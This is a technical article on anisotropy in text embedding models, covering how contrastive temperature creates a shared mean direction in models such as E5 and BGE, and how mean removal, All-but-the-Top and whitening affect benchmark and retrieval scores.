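E5's developers say in their model card, *e5 large*, that cosines between 0.7 and 1.0 are expected because they trained with a temperature of 0.01. One of them gave more detail in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a thread started by the Hugging Face user karmiq. karmiq had compared "cat" with three other words in multilingual-e5-base and in a multilingual MiniLM model from the sentence-transformers library.

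| Compared with "cat" | multilingual-e5-base | Multilingual MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.897 | 0.313 |
| house | 0.883 | 0.264 |
| clock | 0.872 | 0.039 |

Both models rank the words in the same order, but the E5 scores span only 0.025. The developer replied that sentence-transformers models use a temperature of 0.05 by default, and that a lower temperature concentrates the scores in a narrow range. The developer added that the lower temperature also improved ranking in preliminary experiments.

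The loss formula allows scores to stay within a narrow range. Suppose a batch contains 999 non-matching texts with equal scores. To reduce the loss to 0.01, the match must score about 11.5τ higher than they do, where τ is the temperature. This gap is 0.12 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.58 at 0.05.

The loss is the same wherever this range lies on the cosine scale, so scores of 0.1 and −0.02 would give the same loss as 1.0 and 0.88. In a model with a single encoder, however, identical texts always score 1 and near-identical texts usually score close to 1. If many matching pairs are close paraphrases, the top of the range is fixed near 1, and a low temperature lets unrelated texts score not far below it. A model with m² = 0.72 and otherwise well-spread embeddings would score unrelated texts at about 0.72 and identical texts at 1, which fits the range on the model card.

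### Why vision research reached the opposite conclusion

Research on images has found that low temperatures spread embeddings out. Manna, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Scaled Temperature in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, explain this by how the total push is divided among non-matching images. An image with cosine similarity c to the query receives a share proportional to exp(c/τ), where τ is the temperature, so at a low temperature the nearest images receive almost all of the push. This breaks up dense local groups, which Manna and colleagues say makes the space more uniform.

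The two findings can partly coexist because uniformity depends on both the average A and the variance V. Suppose a model trained at a high temperature forms tight groups, with A = 0 and V = 0.16, which gives a uniformity of about −1.68. A model with A = 0.1 and V = 0.01 scores better, at −1.78, despite having a shared direction that the first model lacks. A low temperature can improve uniformity in this way by separating near neighbours.

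This doesn't explain an average cosine of 0.72, which makes uniformity poor however small the variance is. Initialization may also matter, since vision researchers often train from random weights, while text embedding models usually start from a pretrained encoder with a strong shared direction. Pushing near neighbours apart does little to remove a component they all share.

### Temperatures and mean norms of released models

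The table compares the temperatures of released models with the mean norms that Ren and colleagues measured. The last column applies the formula for τ′, using the mean norm as m.

| Model | Temperature | Pooling | Mean norm | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 models | 0.01 | mean | 0.83–0.86 | 0.032–0.038 |
| bge-base-en | 0.01 | first token | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.01, if unchanged | first token | 0.59 | 0.015 |
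| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.05, if the library default | mean | 0.19 | 0.052 |

The E5 models and the original BGE model have low temperatures and large means, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a higher temperature and a small mean, which fits the developers' explanation. The models' effective temperatures are also much closer together than their nominal ones. But they differ in pretrained encoder, training data and dimension too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature.

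The two versions of BGE are harder to explain this way. The model card for BAAI's *bge-base-en-v1.5* also attributes similarities between about 0.6 and 1 to a temperature of 0.01, and recommends version 1.5 because it "alleviates the issue". It gives no separate temperature for version 1.5 and doesn't explain what changed in training. If the temperature stayed at 0.01, something else must have lowered the mean norm. The average score on 56 benchmark tasks hardly changed, from 63.36 to 63.55, so models of similar quality can have very different means.

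Inheritance can't be the only source of the mean. GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a far higher mean norm than all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model it started from, so its further training must have created most of the shared direction. This comparison would be a much more useful test if we knew the loss and temperature used in that training.

### What happens during training

SimCSE, a contrastive method that Tianyu Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Danqi Chen introduced in 2021, came with a theoretical argument that the loss reduces anisotropy. Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed (2022), in *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning*, restate it. The part of the loss that pushes texts apart is at least as large as

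(1/(τN²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ · hⱼ = ‖μ‖²/τ

where the hᵢ are the text embeddings. If all their dot products are positive, their sum is also an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of the similarity matrix. Reducing the sum should therefore make the variance less concentrated in one direction.

However, the argument covers only half of the loss. With a mean norm of 0.85 and a temperature of 0.01, the shared component raises that half by ‖μ‖²/τ, or about 72. The other half decreases as matching texts become more similar, and the shared component lowers it by the same 72. The two cancel, so the mean's only remaining effect is the change in effective temperature.

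Xiao and colleagues then measured the effect of contrastive training by comparing all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with the pretrained encoders they came from, using 1,359 sentences from a similarity benchmark. In the last layer, the average cosine similarity between random tokens from different sentences fell almost to zero in both models. It fell less in the middle layers.

The large coordinates also stopped dominating similarity. In the pretrained MPNet encoder, one of 768 coordinates accounted for 55 percent of the similarity between occurrences of the same token in different sentences. After contrastive training, the largest coordinate accounted for 0.5 percent, and it took 209 coordinates to account for half of the similarity.

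These figures describe hidden states, not text embeddings, and averaging hidden states into an embedding can strengthen a weak shared direction. Averaging probably added little here, because the tokens of a sentence had moved close together. After training, the typical cosine between a token and its sentence's average was about 0.83 in all-mpnet-base-v2, even after subtracting the average cosine between random tokens.

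Xiao and colleagues also varied the temperature, so their study is the most direct evidence for a single text encoder. They trained MPNet on 314,000 pairs in which one sentence implies the other, running 4,912 steps with 64 pairs per batch each time. Among temperatures of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, higher values produced a lower average cosine between random tokens. In a second comparison, with temperatures from 0.001 to 1, setting the temperature too low raised the average cosine above its value before training.

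This result supports the E5 developers' account and goes beyond it, since a very low temperature increased the concentration instead of just preserving it. However, the result comes from short training runs on one encoder and from measurements on tokens.

The InfoNCE loss depends on the gaps between the match's cosine and those of the other texts, divided by the temperature. Adding the same number to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged, so a cosine of 0 has no special role. The explanation from Xiao and colleagues is therefore only partly right, because it treats 0 as a threshold below which the loss does little to push unrelated texts further apart. Their related observation that doubling the temperature requires a gap twice as large for the same loss does follow from the formula.

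Batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256 led to similar average cosines at the end of training. The average cosine fell more slowly with first-token pooling than with mean pooling, and was still falling when training stopped. BGE uses first-token pooling, which could contribute to its large mean, although E5 reaches similar values with mean pooling.

### Can a low temperature create a shared direction?

Mager and colleagues studied a related effect in models with two encoders. CLIP, for example, embeds images with one network and captions with another, and the two sets of embeddings usually end up in separate regions. To test whether the loss itself causes this separation, Mager and colleagues trained two small vision transformers on pictures of handwritten digits. Each encoder received a differently altered version of the same picture. The encoders started with identical weights, so there was no initial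 separation.

At a temperature of 0.01, the average embeddings of the two encoders ended up 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier could always identify which encoder had produced an embedding. The distance fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and then stayed about the same up to 1.0, so low-temperature training had created the separation.

Mager and colleagues explain why the shared direction remains by considering a model that can't avoid all ranking errors. When a non-matching item scores higher than the match, the loss at a very low temperature is roughly the difference between the two scores divided by τ. The model can reduce this loss by moving all scores closer to their average, even though doing so doesn't correct the error.

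A shared direction in a single encoder has the same effect, because it multiplies every score difference by 1 − m². The table gives the loss for each outcome when a query has one close competitor whose r · r′ differs from the match's by 0.1.

| Temperature | Shared component m | Loss if the match ranks first | Loss if the competitor ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 2.8 |
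| 0.05 | 0 | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the shared component lowers the average loss if the model gets more than about 0.8 percent of such close comparisons wrong; at 0.05, the threshold is about 23 percent. A low temperature could therefore push a single encoder towards a large mean whenever the training data contain ambiguous pairs or mislabelled non-matches. This is also a derivation, but it would fit the rise in average cosine that Xiao and colleagues saw when the temperature was too low, and perhaps the GIST model.

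A shared direction shrinks score differences, but a model could also do this by giving each text a large component unrelated to its meaning. Both methods raise the effective temperature, but the second leaves the mean at zero. The shared direction may be easier to learn because a pretrained encoder usually has one already.

Findings about the distance between two encoders' embeddings don't apply directly to a single text encoder. In a model like CLIP, InfoNCE compares images only with captions, so the two networks can lower the similarity of non-matching pairs by moving all the image embeddings away from all the caption embeddings. In a single encoder, the same network produces both sides of each comparison, and identical inputs always get identical embeddings. Mager and colleagues reduced the distance between the two encoders' embeddings from 0.75 to 0.09, at a temperature of 0.01, by taking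 non-matching items from both encoders.

Another of their results is more relevant to text embeddings. Each encoder's embeddings occupied a much narrower region at a temperature of 0.01 than at 1.0, and this narrowing hardly changed when the separation between encoders disappeared. It therefore doesn't seem to depend on having two separate sets of embeddings. But the experiment used tiny image models with 48 dimensions, and the norm of each encoder's mean embedding would measure the shared direction more directly.

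Mager and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs, and their results show why developers may prefer a low temperature despite these side effects. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.70 reduced the distance between the average image and caption embeddings from 0.88 to 0.02, but it also reduced the share of images for which the correct caption came first from 76 to 50 percent.

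## How can the shared direction be removed, and how much removal helps?

Anyone with access to a model's embeddings can remove the shared direction with a few lines of code and no further training. For embedding models with a large mean, this raises average benchmark scores by less than one percentage point. Whitening, which also equalizes the variance across directions, lowers the scores of such models, although it greatly improved similarity scoring for raw BERT.

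### Subtracting the mean or projecting it out

Ren and colleagues compare two corrections, R1 and R2. R1 centres each embedding and rescales it to length one:

R1: e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

R2 projects out the mean direction and then rescales:

R2: e′ = (e − (e · μ̂) μ̂) / ‖e − (e · μ̂) μ̂‖

For both R1 and R2, the user embeds a large sample of texts once, averages the embeddings to get μ, and then applies the formula to every embedding. R1 subtracts the same vector from every embedding, while R2 subtracts each embedding's projection onto the mean direction, which varies from text to text.

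Take a mean vector of (0.7, 0, 0) and the text embedding e = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), which has length one.

| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector subtracted | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| Remainder | (0.1, 0.36, 0.48) | (0, 0.36, 0.48) |
| Length of remainder | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Result | (0.16, 0.59, 0.79) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

This text leans further towards the mean direction than the average text does, so R1 leaves a small component along it. R2 leaves none.

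If every text had exactly the same component m along the mean direction, R1 and R2 would be identical. Both would turn a cosine of c into

(c − m²) / (1 − m²)

With m = 0.85, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.10. The scores spread over much more of the scale, but their order stays the same. The corrections can change a ranking only because texts differ in how closely they align with the mean. These differences are probably small in a model like multilingual-e5-large-instruct, so a large change in the raw scores can produce only a small change in benchmark results.

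### Errors in the estimated mean

The true mean is unknown, so both corrections use an estimate, μ + ε. Ren and colleagues argue that R2 tolerates errors in this estimate better. They split the error into a part along the mean direction and a part perpendicular to it:

ε = α μ̂ + ε⊥

Before rescaling, R1 gives

e − (μ + ε) = ẽ − α μ̂ − ε⊥

so both parts of the error remain. R2 subtracts the estimate multiplied by the factor e · (μ + ε) / ‖μ + ε‖². To simplify this factor, Ren and colleagues assume that the remainder ẽ is nearly perpendicular to both μ and ε, and that the error is much shorter than μ. The factor is then about

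‖μ‖ (‖μ‖ + α) / (‖μ‖ + α)² = ‖μ‖ / (‖μ‖ + α)

The estimate has a component of ‖μ‖ + α along the mean direction. Multiplying the estimate by this factor makes that component ‖μ‖, the correct amount, so α cancels and R2 leaves approximately ẽ − ε⊥.

R2 uses only the direction of the estimate, so an error in the estimate's length doesn't affect its result. If the estimate in the example were (0.75, 0, 0), R1's remainder would change to (0.05, 0.36, 0.48), while R2's would stay the same. A small error in direction affects both corrections by a similar amount.

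The algebra is correct under these assumptions, but sampling error is probably too small to matter here. The remainders in multilingual-e5-large-instruct have a typical length of 0.53, so the mean embedding of 100,000 independent sentences should be off by about 0.53/√100,000, or 0.002. The part of that error along the mean direction is even smaller.

Errors can be much larger when the sample doesn't match the texts in the task. When Ren and colleagues added a classification prompt, this model's mean embedding moved by about 0.46. R2 could cancel only the component of this shift along the new mean direction, which is 0.19. The perpendicular component is 0.42. An error this large also violates the assumption that ε is short.

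R2 also removes any variation between texts along the mean direction, which R1 keeps. The near-orthogonality assumption hides this difference, but in snowflake-arctic-embed-m, where texts vary noticeably along that direction, it could matter more than the estimation error. Either could explain why R2 did better than R1 on retrieval in 35 of 38 models.

### Removing further directions

Mu and Viswanath designed *All-but-the-Top* for word vectors. It subtracts the mean, finds the principal directions u₁, u₂, … of the centred vectors, and projects out the first D of them:

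e′ = ẽ − Σᵢ (uᵢ · ẽ) uᵢ, for i = 1 to D

This is the reverse of the usual way to reduce noise, which keeps the directions of highest variance and discards the weakest. Mu and Viswanath justify removing the top directions by observing that, in the word vectors they examined, the components along the first two were visibly related to word frequency.

"All-but-the-Top" suggests removing about d/100 directions from d-dimensional word vectors, and it removed three from Word2Vec and two from GloVe, both with 300 dimensions. Over seven word-similarity tests, the correlation with human ratings rose by an average of about 1 point for Word2Vec and 2.4 points for GloVe. The paper calls the improvement consistent across all seven tests, but GloVe lost 2.6 points on one of them. When the word vectors were averaged into sentence vectors, scores on 21 sentence-similarity datasets rose by about 4 percent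 on average.

### Whitening

Whitening keeps all the directions but gives them equal variance. Let C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions of the centred embeddings and the diagonal matrix Λ contains their variances. The whitened embedding is

e′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (e − μ)

The procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean.
2. Compute the component of the result along each principal direction.
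3. Divide each component by its standard deviation over the sample.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Dividing each component by its standard deviation changes a text's components from (0.1, 0.001) to (1, 1). The second direction contributed almost nothing to cosine similarity before, and now it counts as much as the first. This rescaling helps if the first direction contains something irrelevant, such as punctuation, but does harm if the second contains only noise.

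*Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) and *WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) proposed whitening for text embeddings within about a week of each other. Su and colleagues reason that the usual formula for cosine assumes perpendicular axes with equal units, and that an uneven cloud of embeddings suggests the axes don't meet that assumption. They call this a heuristic, and it is a weak one, since high variance in a direction may simply reflect real differences between texts.

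They also tested a version that keeps only the first k whitened directions, so the vectors take less storage and are faster to search. ZCA whitening multiplies the whitened vectors by U to rotate them back towards the original coordinates. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) chose it in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* because it changes the original vectors as little as possible. The rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, so ZCA gives the same similarity scores as whitening without it.

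### Weighting by word frequency

A table of word vectors lists "the" once and "isotropy" once, although "the" occurs about a million times as often in English text. An ordinary mean over the table counts both equally. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, weight each word w by its frequency p(w) instead:

μ = Σ_w p(w) v(w)

C = Σ_w p(w) (v(w) − μ)(v(w) − μ)ᵀ

The rest of the procedure is ordinary whitening. It was tested by averaging the corrected word vectors in each sentence and comparing the cosines between the resulting sentence vectors with human ratings on STS-B, a standard similarity benchmark.

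| Correction | GloVe | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centring | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centring, frequency-weighted | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| All-but-the-Top | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Whitening | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Whitening, frequency-weighted | 66.9 | 66.5 |

For Word2Vec, subtracting the weighted mean raises the score by almost 10 points, while subtracting the unweighted mean lowers it slightly. The weighted mean lies close to the vectors of common words, so subtracting it shortens those vectors in particular. Rarer words, which are more informative about a sentence's topic, then have more influence on the sentence's average vector.

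Whitening text embeddings does not require word-frequency weights, because common words already appear in the sampled texts as often as people use them. Yokoi and colleagues checked this on BERT by rescaling its hidden states so that every vocabulary item counted equally. Whitening the rescaled states lowered the similarity score from 63.8 to 60.5, whereas ordinary whitening raised it to 64.9. For RoBERTa, the score rose from 60.8 to 61.3 with rescaling and to 65.6 without it.

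Whitening divides by very small numbers in the directions of lowest variance. This can magnify errors in the vectors of rare words, which are often poorly trained.

### Nine conditions on five embedding models

Ren and colleagues compared these methods, except for frequency weighting, on tasks from the Massive Multilingual Text Embedding Benchmark (MMTEB), a large collection that includes retrieval, classification and clustering. They estimated the mean and the principal directions without task labels, from the same 100,000 Wikipedia sentences they used in their survey of mean norms. The table gives the percentage-point change in average score relative to unmodified embeddings. Each model's average covers only the tasks that finished under all nine conditions, including the unmodified one (333 to 462 tasks, depending on the model). From highest to lowest mean norm, the models are multilingual-e5-large-instruct,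 snowflake-arctic-embed-m, bge-base-en-v1.5, nomic-embed-text-v1 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

| Correction | E5 | Snowflake | BGE | nomic | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | +0.59 | +0.40 | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| R2 | +0.62 | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| All-but-the-Top, D = 1 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +0.26 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| All-but-the-Top, D = 2 | +0.71 | +0.92 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| All-but-the-Top, D = 3 | +0.58 | +0.78 | +0.14 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
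| Centring without rescaling | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Projecting out a random direction | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Full whitening | −5.18 | −0.64 | −1.79 | −0.70 | −0.64 |

The gains from R1, R2 and All-but-the-Top are all below one point. They are largest in the two models with the largest mean norms and near zero in nomic and MiniLM. In the larger panel of 38 models, R2 also improved classification more for models with larger mean norms. Removing a second direction helps E5 and Snowflake slightly, but both do worse with three directions removed than with two.

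Full whitening lowers the score of every model, but not because it removes the mean. R1 and whitening both centre and rescale the embeddings, so the gap between their scores isolates the effect of equalizing the variances. Equalizing them lowers the score by 5.8 points in E5, 2.0 in BGE, 1.0 in Snowflake and 0.7 to 0.8 in the other two.

Removing a random direction is a useful control because it rules out that deleting just any dimension helps. Ren and colleagues repeated the test with three more random directions on Snowflake. The average gain over all four was 0.005 points, about 1 percent of R2's gain on the same tasks.

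Centring without rescaling must give the same results as R1 wherever a task compares texts by cosine, because cosine ignores length. The difference between +0.07 and +0.59 for E5 must therefore come from tasks that use dot products, distances or a trained classifier. Centring alone leaves the distances between texts unchanged. Rescaling then stretches E5's remainders from a typical length of 0.53 to 1. This nearly doubles the differences between texts, and some classifiers are sensitive to that change.

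Part of the gain could come from longer vectors rather than from removing the mean direction. Projecting out a random direction doesn't test this, because it hardly changes a vector's length. A better control would be to multiply the centred vectors by a constant.

### Why removing another direction changes so little

R2 removes the mean direction, while All-but-the-Top with D = 1 subtracts the mean and then removes the first principal direction of the centred embeddings. In E5, BGE and nomic, that principal direction is almost perpendicular to the mean direction. The two methods' scores still differ by at most 0.18 points in every model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the scores agree because both methods remove the shared mean, and that the extra step in All-but-the-Top has little effect.

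The R1 row supports their reading more directly. R1 is All-but-the-Top with D = 0, so comparing R1 with All-but-the-Top shows the effect of removing the extra direction. In E5, BGE, nomic and MiniLM, removing that direction changes the score by at most 0.05 points. A single direction usually accounts for little of the variance in such models, only about 2.5 percent in MiniLM.

Snowflake is different because removing its first principal direction adds 0.47 points to R1's gain, and R2 gains 0.29 points more than R1. The first principal direction has a cosine of 0.51 with the mean direction, so both methods remove some of the variation between texts along the mean, which R1 leaves in place. This variation may be what hurts Snowflake most, but that is a guess, because the comparison includes only one model of this kind.

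### Why whitening helped BERT

In 2021, Huang and colleagues whitened text embeddings from 24 encoders and found a higher average score on similarity tasks in every case. BERT-base rose from 63.0 to 67.8, and LayoutLM-base, a model trained on scanned documents, rose from 29.3 to 62.2. These gains seem to contradict the losses from whitening, but the two sets of experiments differ in the encoders, the tasks and the data used to fit the whitening.

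Most of the 24 encoders had not been trained to compare texts. LaBSE, which had been trained to match sentences with their translations, started with the highest score, 71.6, and gained only 0.15 points. Su and colleagues saw a similar difference between BERT and Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a version of BERT trained on natural language inference (NLI) data, where people label whether one sentence implies another. They fitted the whitening either on NLI sentences or on each test dataset's sentences, without using the ratings. The table gives the average similarity score over their seven datasets.

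| Model | No whitening | Fitted on NLI | Fitted on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.7 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| BERT-large | 62.6 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| SBERT-base | 75.0 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| SBERT-large | 76.6 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Whitening improves BERT by 4 to 6 points and SBERT by at most 2. This difference makes sense because BERT's original training never compares two texts by cosine. Its directions of highest variance may have little to do with meaning, so reducing their weight can easily help. Embedding training such as SBERT's adjusts the variances to make the cosines useful, and whitening undoes part of that adjustment. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) likewise reports that whitening helps dot-product search when the embeddings are anisotropic.

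Results from keeping fewer directions support this explanation. When Su and colleagues kept only 256 whitened directions for the base models and 384 for the large ones, the average score rose in all eight settings. The gains ranged from almost zero for BERT-base to 1.9 points for SBERT-large. Whitening magnifies the dropped directions most, and these seem to contain more noise than meaning.

The effect of whitening depends on the task, even with the same encoder. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested eight models on similarity scoring and classification. Whitening improved raw BERT's similarity scores, as in the earlier work, but lowered its average accuracy on seven classification datasets from 79.5 to 76.3 percent. Average accuracy also fell for the other seven models. On similarity scoring, whitening helped the raw LLaMA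 models but made an OpenAI embedding model worse. The 2021 papers relied almost entirely on similarity tests, whereas MMTEB includes hundreds of classification and retrieval tasks.

Even among similarity tests, the benefit varies by dataset. Su and colleagues raised BERT-base's STS-B score from 59.0 to 68.2 by fitting whitening on NLI sentences, and to 71.3 by fitting it on STS-B's own sentences. On SICK-R, another of the seven datasets, fitting on its own sentences lowered the score from 63.8 to 60.6. Huang and colleagues also found lower SICK-R scores for 15 of the 24 encoders, although the encoders' average scores rose.

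Fitting whitening on a small dataset is a more serious risk because it can erase all information about which texts belong together. If the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are texts, whitening makes every pair of those texts equally similar, with a cosine of −1/(N − 1) for N texts. This may explain the worst results that Forooghi and colleagues report. With LLaMA's 4,096-dimensional embeddings, accuracy fell from 90 to 61 percent on a two-way classification dataset of 3,777 texts, and from 87 to 76 percent on a dataset of 10,664 texts.

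The encoder and the tasks are more likely reasons for the opposite results than the fitting data. Ren and colleagues had about 100 sentences per dimension, so a shortage of text can't explain the losses they found. Encyclopedia text can also work, since Ono and colleagues fitted their whitening on 100,000 samples from WikiText-103 and it improved similarity scores for highly anisotropic models. To separate the effects of the encoder and tasks from that of the fitting data, someone would have to whiten raw BERT and an embedding model on the same corpus and test both on the same MMTEB tasks.

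## Does anisotropy harm retrieval?

A large shared direction does little harm to most rankings, because it raises the scores of all documents by nearly the same amount. Removing it slightly improves search results in many models but worsens them in some. The shared direction causes more trouble when software relies on the scores themselves, for example by accepting every pair above a fixed similarity.

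### When a shared direction changes the order

A search system embeds the query and every document, then sorts the documents by their similarity to the query. Adding the same number to every similarity leaves the order unchanged. One of E5's developers told GiliGold that a model is good as long as relevant pairs outscore irrelevant ones, "even if the score difference is small".

However, the shared direction adds the same amount to every score only if all documents have the same component along it. Let a be the query's component along the mean direction μ̂ and b the document's, and let q⊥ and d⊥ be the parts perpendicular to μ̂. The score is then

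q · d = a·b + q⊥ · d⊥

For a given query, a is fixed, so the first term varies only with b. In a model with a large mean, a is positive for almost every query. The first term therefore adds more to the scores of documents closer to the mean direction, whatever the query is about.

In this example, the query has a component of 0.85.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the mean direction, b | 0.90 | 0.80 |
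| First term, 0.85 × b | 0.765 | 0.680 |
| Second term, q⊥ · d⊥ | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Raw cosine | 0.865 | 0.850 |
| Cosine after R2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The raw cosine ranks A first because of A's larger bonus. R2, which projects out the mean direction and rescales, ranks B first. The rescaling restores part of A's advantage because it divides each second term by the length of d⊥, which is 0.44 for A and 0.60 for B. If A's second term had been 0.13, A would have stayed first under R2.

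Only human judgments of relevance can show which order is better, because neither is right by definition. The bonus helps if documents near the mean direction are relevant more often than others, much as a search engine may benefit from preferring popular pages. Contrastive training also uses raw cosines, so it can push down documents that rank too high, at least if they resemble the training data.

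The gap of 0.10 between the two components is also larger than we should expect in many models. If the embeddings of multilingual-e5-large-instruct were spread evenly around their mean, the values of b for two random documents would typically differ by about 0.023, which would change the first term by about 0.02. A difference of 0.07 in the cosine between q⊥ and d⊥ would change the score by the same amount. The bonus can therefore reorder documents with similar scores, but it would rarely lift an irrelevant document above a clearly relevant one.

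### Results for 38 models

Ren and colleagues tested R2 on up to 182 retrieval tasks per model. For each model, they computed a t-statistic by dividing the average change in score by its standard error. They counted a model as better if t was above 2 and as worse if it was below −2. By this count, R2 improved 22 models, left 12 unchanged and made 4 worse.

The t-statistic measures how consistent a change is, not how large it is. A second statistic from the same study can be used to calculate the average change relative to the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks.

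| Model | Mean norm | t | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 9.5 | +0.50 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 8.0 | +0.07 |
| bge-base-en | 0.82 | 9.6 | +0.05 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 5.5 | +0.02 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 3.6 | +0.005 |
| e5-small | 0.86 | −1.2 | −0.007 |
| sentence-t5-large | 0.81 | −4.4 | −0.014 |

If a model's task scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a change of +0.07 is less than 2 points and a change of +0.02 is half a point. Outside the Snowflake family, the gains are mostly small even when they are consistent.

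The five Snowflake models contribute about 80 percent of the summed retrieval effect. Across all task types, they account for 223 of the 248 cases where R2 raised a score by more than 10 points. Without them, R2 improved 17 of 33 models, and the average t fell from 2.99 to 1.99.

The Snowflake gains may partly reflect a fault in the uncorrected runs. On SciFact, which tests whether a model can find scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, R2 raised the score of snowflake-arctic-embed-m by 0.58. The maximum score is 1, so the model's uncorrected score was at most 0.42. In Chen and colleagues' study of sticky tokens, e5-base scored 0.72 on the same test and bge-base-en-v1.5 scored 0.74.

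The Snowflake model should be at least competitive with these. *Arctic-Embed* (2024) reports that each of its models had the best retrieval accuracy for its size on a public leaderboard at release. *Arctic-Embed 2.0* (2024) reports an average retrieval score of 0.549 for the medium-sized model and 0.502 for an E5 model of the same size. A missing query prompt or another setup mismatch could explain the low starting score. If so, R2 would have partly repaired a faulty setup, and its gains would be weak evidence about its effect on Snowflake models that run as intended.

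The Snowflake models also produce most of the apparent relationship between mean norm and retrieval gain.

| Mean norm | Models | Average t | Average t without Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Above 0.75 | 20 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Without Snowflake, the models with the smallest means, of which there are only two, gain almost as consistently as those with the largest. The four models that R2 made worse are two Sentence-T5 models, with mean norms of 0.84 and 0.81, and two multilingual Granite models, with mean norms of 0.71 and 0.69. A large mean norm therefore doesn't reliably predict that removing the mean direction will help retrieval. The count of 22 improved models doesn't generalise to all embedding models, because the panel favours those with high mean norms.

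R1, which subtracts the mean vector instead, made seven models worse. The score formula suggests a reason. With m for the mean norm, R1 changes the first term, before rescaling, to

(a − m)·b + a constant for the query

R1 therefore cancels the bonus only for queries whose component equals m, the average over Wikipedia sentences. Short search queries may have a different average component. If their component is smaller than m, R1 overcorrects and favours documents far from the mean direction. R2 removes the first term for every query. This could explain the largest difference between the two methods, in potion-multilingual-128M, where t was −8.9 with R1 and +2.7 with R2.

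### Earlier experiments with BERT

Before these tests, researchers had tried to make retrieval models more isotropic, with conflicting results. Their experiments use nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents among the first ten results, and more credit for those ranked higher. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

Jung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned BERT into two retrieval models, RepBERT and ColBERT. RepBERT adds up a text's hidden states into a single vector. ColBERT keeps one vector per token and adds up the cosines between query tokens and document tokens. They then whitened either the token vectors or, for RepBERT, the whole-text vectors. The table gives nDCG@10 before and after whitening.

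| Collection | ColBERT, tokens | RepBERT, tokens | RepBERT, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.590 → 0.630 | 0.330 → 0.388 | 0.330 → 0.406 |
| Robust04 | 0.402 → 0.423 | 0.344 → 0.373 | 0.344 → 0.347 |
| ClueWeb09b | 0.288 → 0.301 | 0.193 → 0.237 | 0.193 → 0.219 |

Whitening also helped models trained on one collection and tested on another. ColBERT trained on MS MARCO scored 0.343 on Robust04 without whitening and 0.412 with it. The latter is slightly above the 0.402 it scored without whitening when trained on Robust04 itself.

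The gains don't closely follow the increase in isotropy. Jung and colleagues also tried NICE, a small invertible network that learns to turn the vectors into a round, normally distributed cloud. On MS MARCO, whitening lowered the average cosine of ColBERT's vectors from 0.22 to 0.01 and raised nDCG@10 by 6.8 percent. NICE lowered the average cosine only to 0.19 but still raised nDCG@10 by 5.4 percent. Much of the improvement probably comes from something other than reducing the shared direction, such as a better balance between the remaining directions. *A Replicability Study of XTR* (2026), which examines a successor to ColBERT, similarly calls anisotropy "a useful but incomplete lens" for understanding its score distributions.

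These results also may not apply to current embedding models. Jung and colleagues started from plain BERT, used batches of 16, and reordered lists of candidate documents instead of searching whole collections. Whitening also helped raw BERT on similarity tests, but when Ren and colleagues whitened five embedding models, the average score of each one fell.

In *Query-focused Referentiability Learning for Zero-shot Retrieval*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025) added isotropy during training instead. They trained three BERT-based models on MS MARCO, with and without a penalty on the average cosine similarity between passages, and then searched whole collections. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 19 datasets. The last two columns leave out Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question.

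| Model | Normal | With penalty | Normal, without Quora | With penalty, without Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 32.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.2 |
| Condenser | 34.1 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 30.5 |
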